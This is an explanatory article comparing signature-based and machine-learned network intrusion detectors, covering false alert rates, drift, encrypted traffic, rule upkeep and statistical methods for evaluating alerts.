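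The benign row shows two false alerts in a working week, from a dataset that imitated only 25 users. At the same rate per user, a company that monitors 150,000 addresses, about as many as this one does, would get 2,400 false alerts a day. The original rules raised roughly 6,300 alerts a day in production. Learned detectors got their near-perfect scores on the same small, tidy network, so their false alerts need to be scaled up in the same way.

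### Tests on the same traffic

Direct comparisons are rare. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports what its authors believe is the first published test of an embedded learned detector and a production signature system on the same data, hardware and network layout. The test used a 2011 recording of Neris, malicious software that takes control of computers. Suricata, with 50,010 Emerging Threats rules from May 2026, raised no alerts. The learned detector found every attack, and its F1 score of 0.9985 implies a precision of 99.7% on that recording.

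This result is weak evidence against signatures. The rules were current, but the malware was 15 years old, and Emerging Threats periodically deletes rules for attackers' servers that no longer exist. A configuration problem could also have produced the zero. The traffic was recorded at the Czech Technical University on machines with public addresses, but Suricata by default treats only private address ranges as inside the network. If the testers kept that default, many signatures for traffic leaving an infected machine could not have matched.

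The paper says its result supports Sommer and Paxson because signatures need prior knowledge of a threat and learned detectors do not. Sommer and Paxson argued almost the reverse, that learned detectors work best on activity like that in their training data. One recording also can't show how many false alerts the detector would raise on an ordinary network, where attacks are far rarer.

Other comparisons are even weaker. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems in IoT* (2025) reports that learned detectors use less processor time and energy than Snort, but it takes the Snort figures from other papers. The campus test by Jacobs and colleagues used Suricata's alerts as the correct answers, so it could not show that a learned detector was more accurate than Suricata.

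*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) comes closer to daily use. A transport college in Ho Chi Minh City sends a copy of its traffic to Suricata and to a random forest, and software matches their alerts by time and network context. The random forest for benchmark records uses 41 features, but the one for live traffic uses only the 21 that the college's flow tool can supply, so the first model's scores describe a detector that the college does not run on its network. The paper reports the gap between benchmark and deployment as a finding and does not use the offline scores to predict live performance.

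No published study has convincingly shown that either signatures or learned detectors are more reliable on a live network. A fair test would need several weeks of traffic, signatures from the same period, equal effort in tuning both detectors, and a check of each alert against evidence that neither detector produced, such as a server's login records.

### New attacks and old rules

*A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes signatures as unable by design to detect previously unseen attacks, which is true of signatures that match one program's exact text but not always of those that describe behaviour. One rule in Teuwen and colleagues' study, last updated in 2014, looks for repeated failed lookups of random-looking website names, which are typical of the Zeus malware. During the study, it caught a different infection that used a similar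 technique.

The 42 incidents show a need for both new and old rules. Rules less than eight days old helped detect seven incidents, and in four of these no older rule raised an alert. In ten others, the only rules that fired had gone more than two years without an update, so a team that removed its old rules every year would have missed those incidents.

Learned detectors may recognise a new attack whose sizes and timings resemble an old one's. As with the Zeus rule, this is luck, but it is harder to predict, because a person can read the Zeus rule and see which new attacks it would cover.

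Signatures also raise alerts earlier in many cases. Features such as total bytes and duration can be computed only once a flow has finished, as *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion* points out, so a detector that depends on them raises its alert after the connection has closed. A signature can match while the attack is still going on.

### Encrypted traffic

The same paper states that signatures fail completely on encrypted content. They can still match unencrypted traffic around it. In 32 of the 42 incidents, a rule had matched a suspicious name in a DNS request, the lookup that turns a website's name into an address. That share is high partly because the sensors at the larger customer mainly watched DNS servers. It would fall if more machines encrypted their lookups.

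Signatures can also match a JA3 hash, a short fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection. The rule writers Teuwen and colleagues interviewed found these hashes useful but limited, because it is hard to find out how many harmless programs share a fingerprint.

Learned detectors have their clearest advantage on encrypted traffic, because they can measure packet sizes, directions and timings without decrypting it. The team still has to test whether those measurements separate attacks from harmless connections on a particular network.

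### When the network changes

Networks change constantly, often without anyone telling the analysts. One interviewee in Alahmadi and colleagues' study described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, which machines use to test connections and report errors. It came from a new security tool somebody had installed, but even the networking team at the next desks didn't know the source.

The gradual loss of accuracy that follows such changes is called drift. The learned rule from the first section, which flags connections to port 22 when the server sends fewer than 3,000 bytes, shows how it can happen. In 2022 OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, adopted a new method of setting up encryption that adds about 1,000 bytes to what the server sends. A refused login that used to take 2,600 bytes would then take about 3,600, so after the upgrade the rule would miss the attacks it was trained on. This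 failure would be hard to notice, because the detector also raises no alerts when there are no attacks.

The upgrade would not affect the hand-written signature that counts new connections to port 22. But signatures also become less reliable over time, because attackers abandon known addresses and harmless programs start doing what only malware used to do. One Emerging Threats rule matches the default name that programs written in Go use in web requests, because some malware keeps that default. Some legitimate networking software keeps it too, and a single such program can set off the rule with every request.

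The usual remedy for drift in a learned detector is to retrain it on recent traffic. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* notes that if an attacker is already active, a detector that learns normal behaviour can learn the attack as part of it.

### Repair and upkeep

A rule writer can add an exception to a signature in minutes, which is one reason practitioners prefer to keep signatures alongside any learned tool. But at the company that Vermeer and colleagues studied, the median time before someone updated a rule involved in a false positive incident was 13 days. For most other kinds of incident, it was more than 30 days.

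There are no comparable field figures for learned detectors. To reduce false alarms, a team can raise the score at which the detector alerts, but that affects every kind of attack. It can also retrain the model with new examples, which may change how the model classifies unrelated traffic, or add a written exception after the model, for example to discard alerts about the backup server. Adding an exception is as quick as editing a signature, but it gives the team one more written rule to maintain.

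Most of the work of maintaining signatures is adding new ones. Between 65% and 97% of the rules in the collections that Vermeer and colleagues examined never had a meaningful update while in use. A supplier can also spread the cost of writing a rule over thousands of customers. Labelled traffic is harder to share because what counts as harmless differs from one network to the next, so each organisation has to do much of the labelling itself.

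### Faster attacks with familiar methods

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, according to "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026).

This seems to favour signatures, since people have already written rules for familiar methods. Speed can even make an attack easier to detect, because an attacker who guesses passwords faster will sooner reach a limit of ten connections per minute. But an AI agent can easily reword a malicious request without changing the method, and a signature that matches one exact phrase would miss the new version. Rules that describe a necessary part of the attack, like the false length in Heartbleed, should be more reliable.

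More attacks would also make every detector look better. If the network at the start of this section had 1,000 attacks a day instead of 100, the same learned detector would raise 990 true alerts and still about 1,000 false ones, so its precision would rise from 9% to 50%. The analysts would have nearly twice as many alerts, many of them about failed attempts, so a rule that checks whether the attack succeeded would become more useful. The agency's own advice was about good security practice, which it said would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

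### Running a learned rule in silence

A team can answer these questions for its own network by running a learned rule alongside the signatures for some weeks and storing the learned rule's alerts without sending them to the analysts on duty. The team should set the rule and its cut-offs before the trial starts. If it adjusts them while looking at the results, it needs fresh traffic for the final count.

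Someone then has to review a random sample of the stored alerts, using login records and other evidence from outside the detector. A sample of signature alerts has to go through the same review, because a precision of 60% might be poor or excellent depending on what precision the team already tolerates. It helps if the reviewers don't know which detector raised each alert.

The size of the sample limits what the team can conclude. Suppose reviewers check 300 alerts and find no false alarms. If a share p of all alerts were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of alerts are false. For a sample of n alerts with no false alarms, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

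If reviewers find 5 false alerts in 100 from a learned rule, its estimated share of false alerts is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%. For a signature with 12 false alerts in 100, the interval is about 6.4% to 20%. The learned rule looks better, but the difference could still be due to chance, and the team would need to review more alerts from both to find out.

These calculations assume that alerts are independent, but often they are not. When Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the noisiest rules, 28% were quiet until a single event made them fire, sometimes thousands of times in a day. If 300 correct alerts come from 30 attackers, the team has seen closer to 30 cases than 300, and the upper limit on the false share is nearer 10% than 1%. Reviewers should group alerts that have the same cause before counting them. They should also sample from the whole period,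 so that the sample can include false alerts caused by occasional events such as a month-end backup or a software update.

### Attacks that neither detector reports

Silent running gives a good measure of false alerts but not of missed attacks, because nobody reviews a flow that raised no alert. A rule with 300 correct alerts may have caught nearly every attack on the network or only one in fifty.

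Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic is impractical when attacks are rare. If the detectors miss 10 attacks in a million flows, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 unflagged flows for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The overlap between the two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose the signatures find 60 attacks and the learned detector finds 50, including 30 that the signatures also found. The learned detector has found half of the signatures' attacks. If it also finds half of all attacks, there were about 100 in total. The two found 80 between them, so about 20 escaped both. This assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, but slow, quiet intrusions are hard for both to detect, so the true number of missed attacks is probably higher.

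Operations centres also don't know which attacks their current signatures miss. In their interviews, Vermeer and colleagues found hardly any process for learning from missed attacks. The company in Teuwen and colleagues' study believed it had missed no incident in 390 days, but it based this belief on its dealings with customers, who may not have known about missed incidents either.

A team can compare signatures and learned detectors more directly by staging attacks. For example, it can guess passwords on its own servers, at several speeds and from several kinds of machine, and count how often each detector responds. It can also store flow records and packets for a few months and run both detectors on them when it discovers an intrusion some other way. These tests still leave out intrusions that nobody discovered and that used methods nobody thought to stage.
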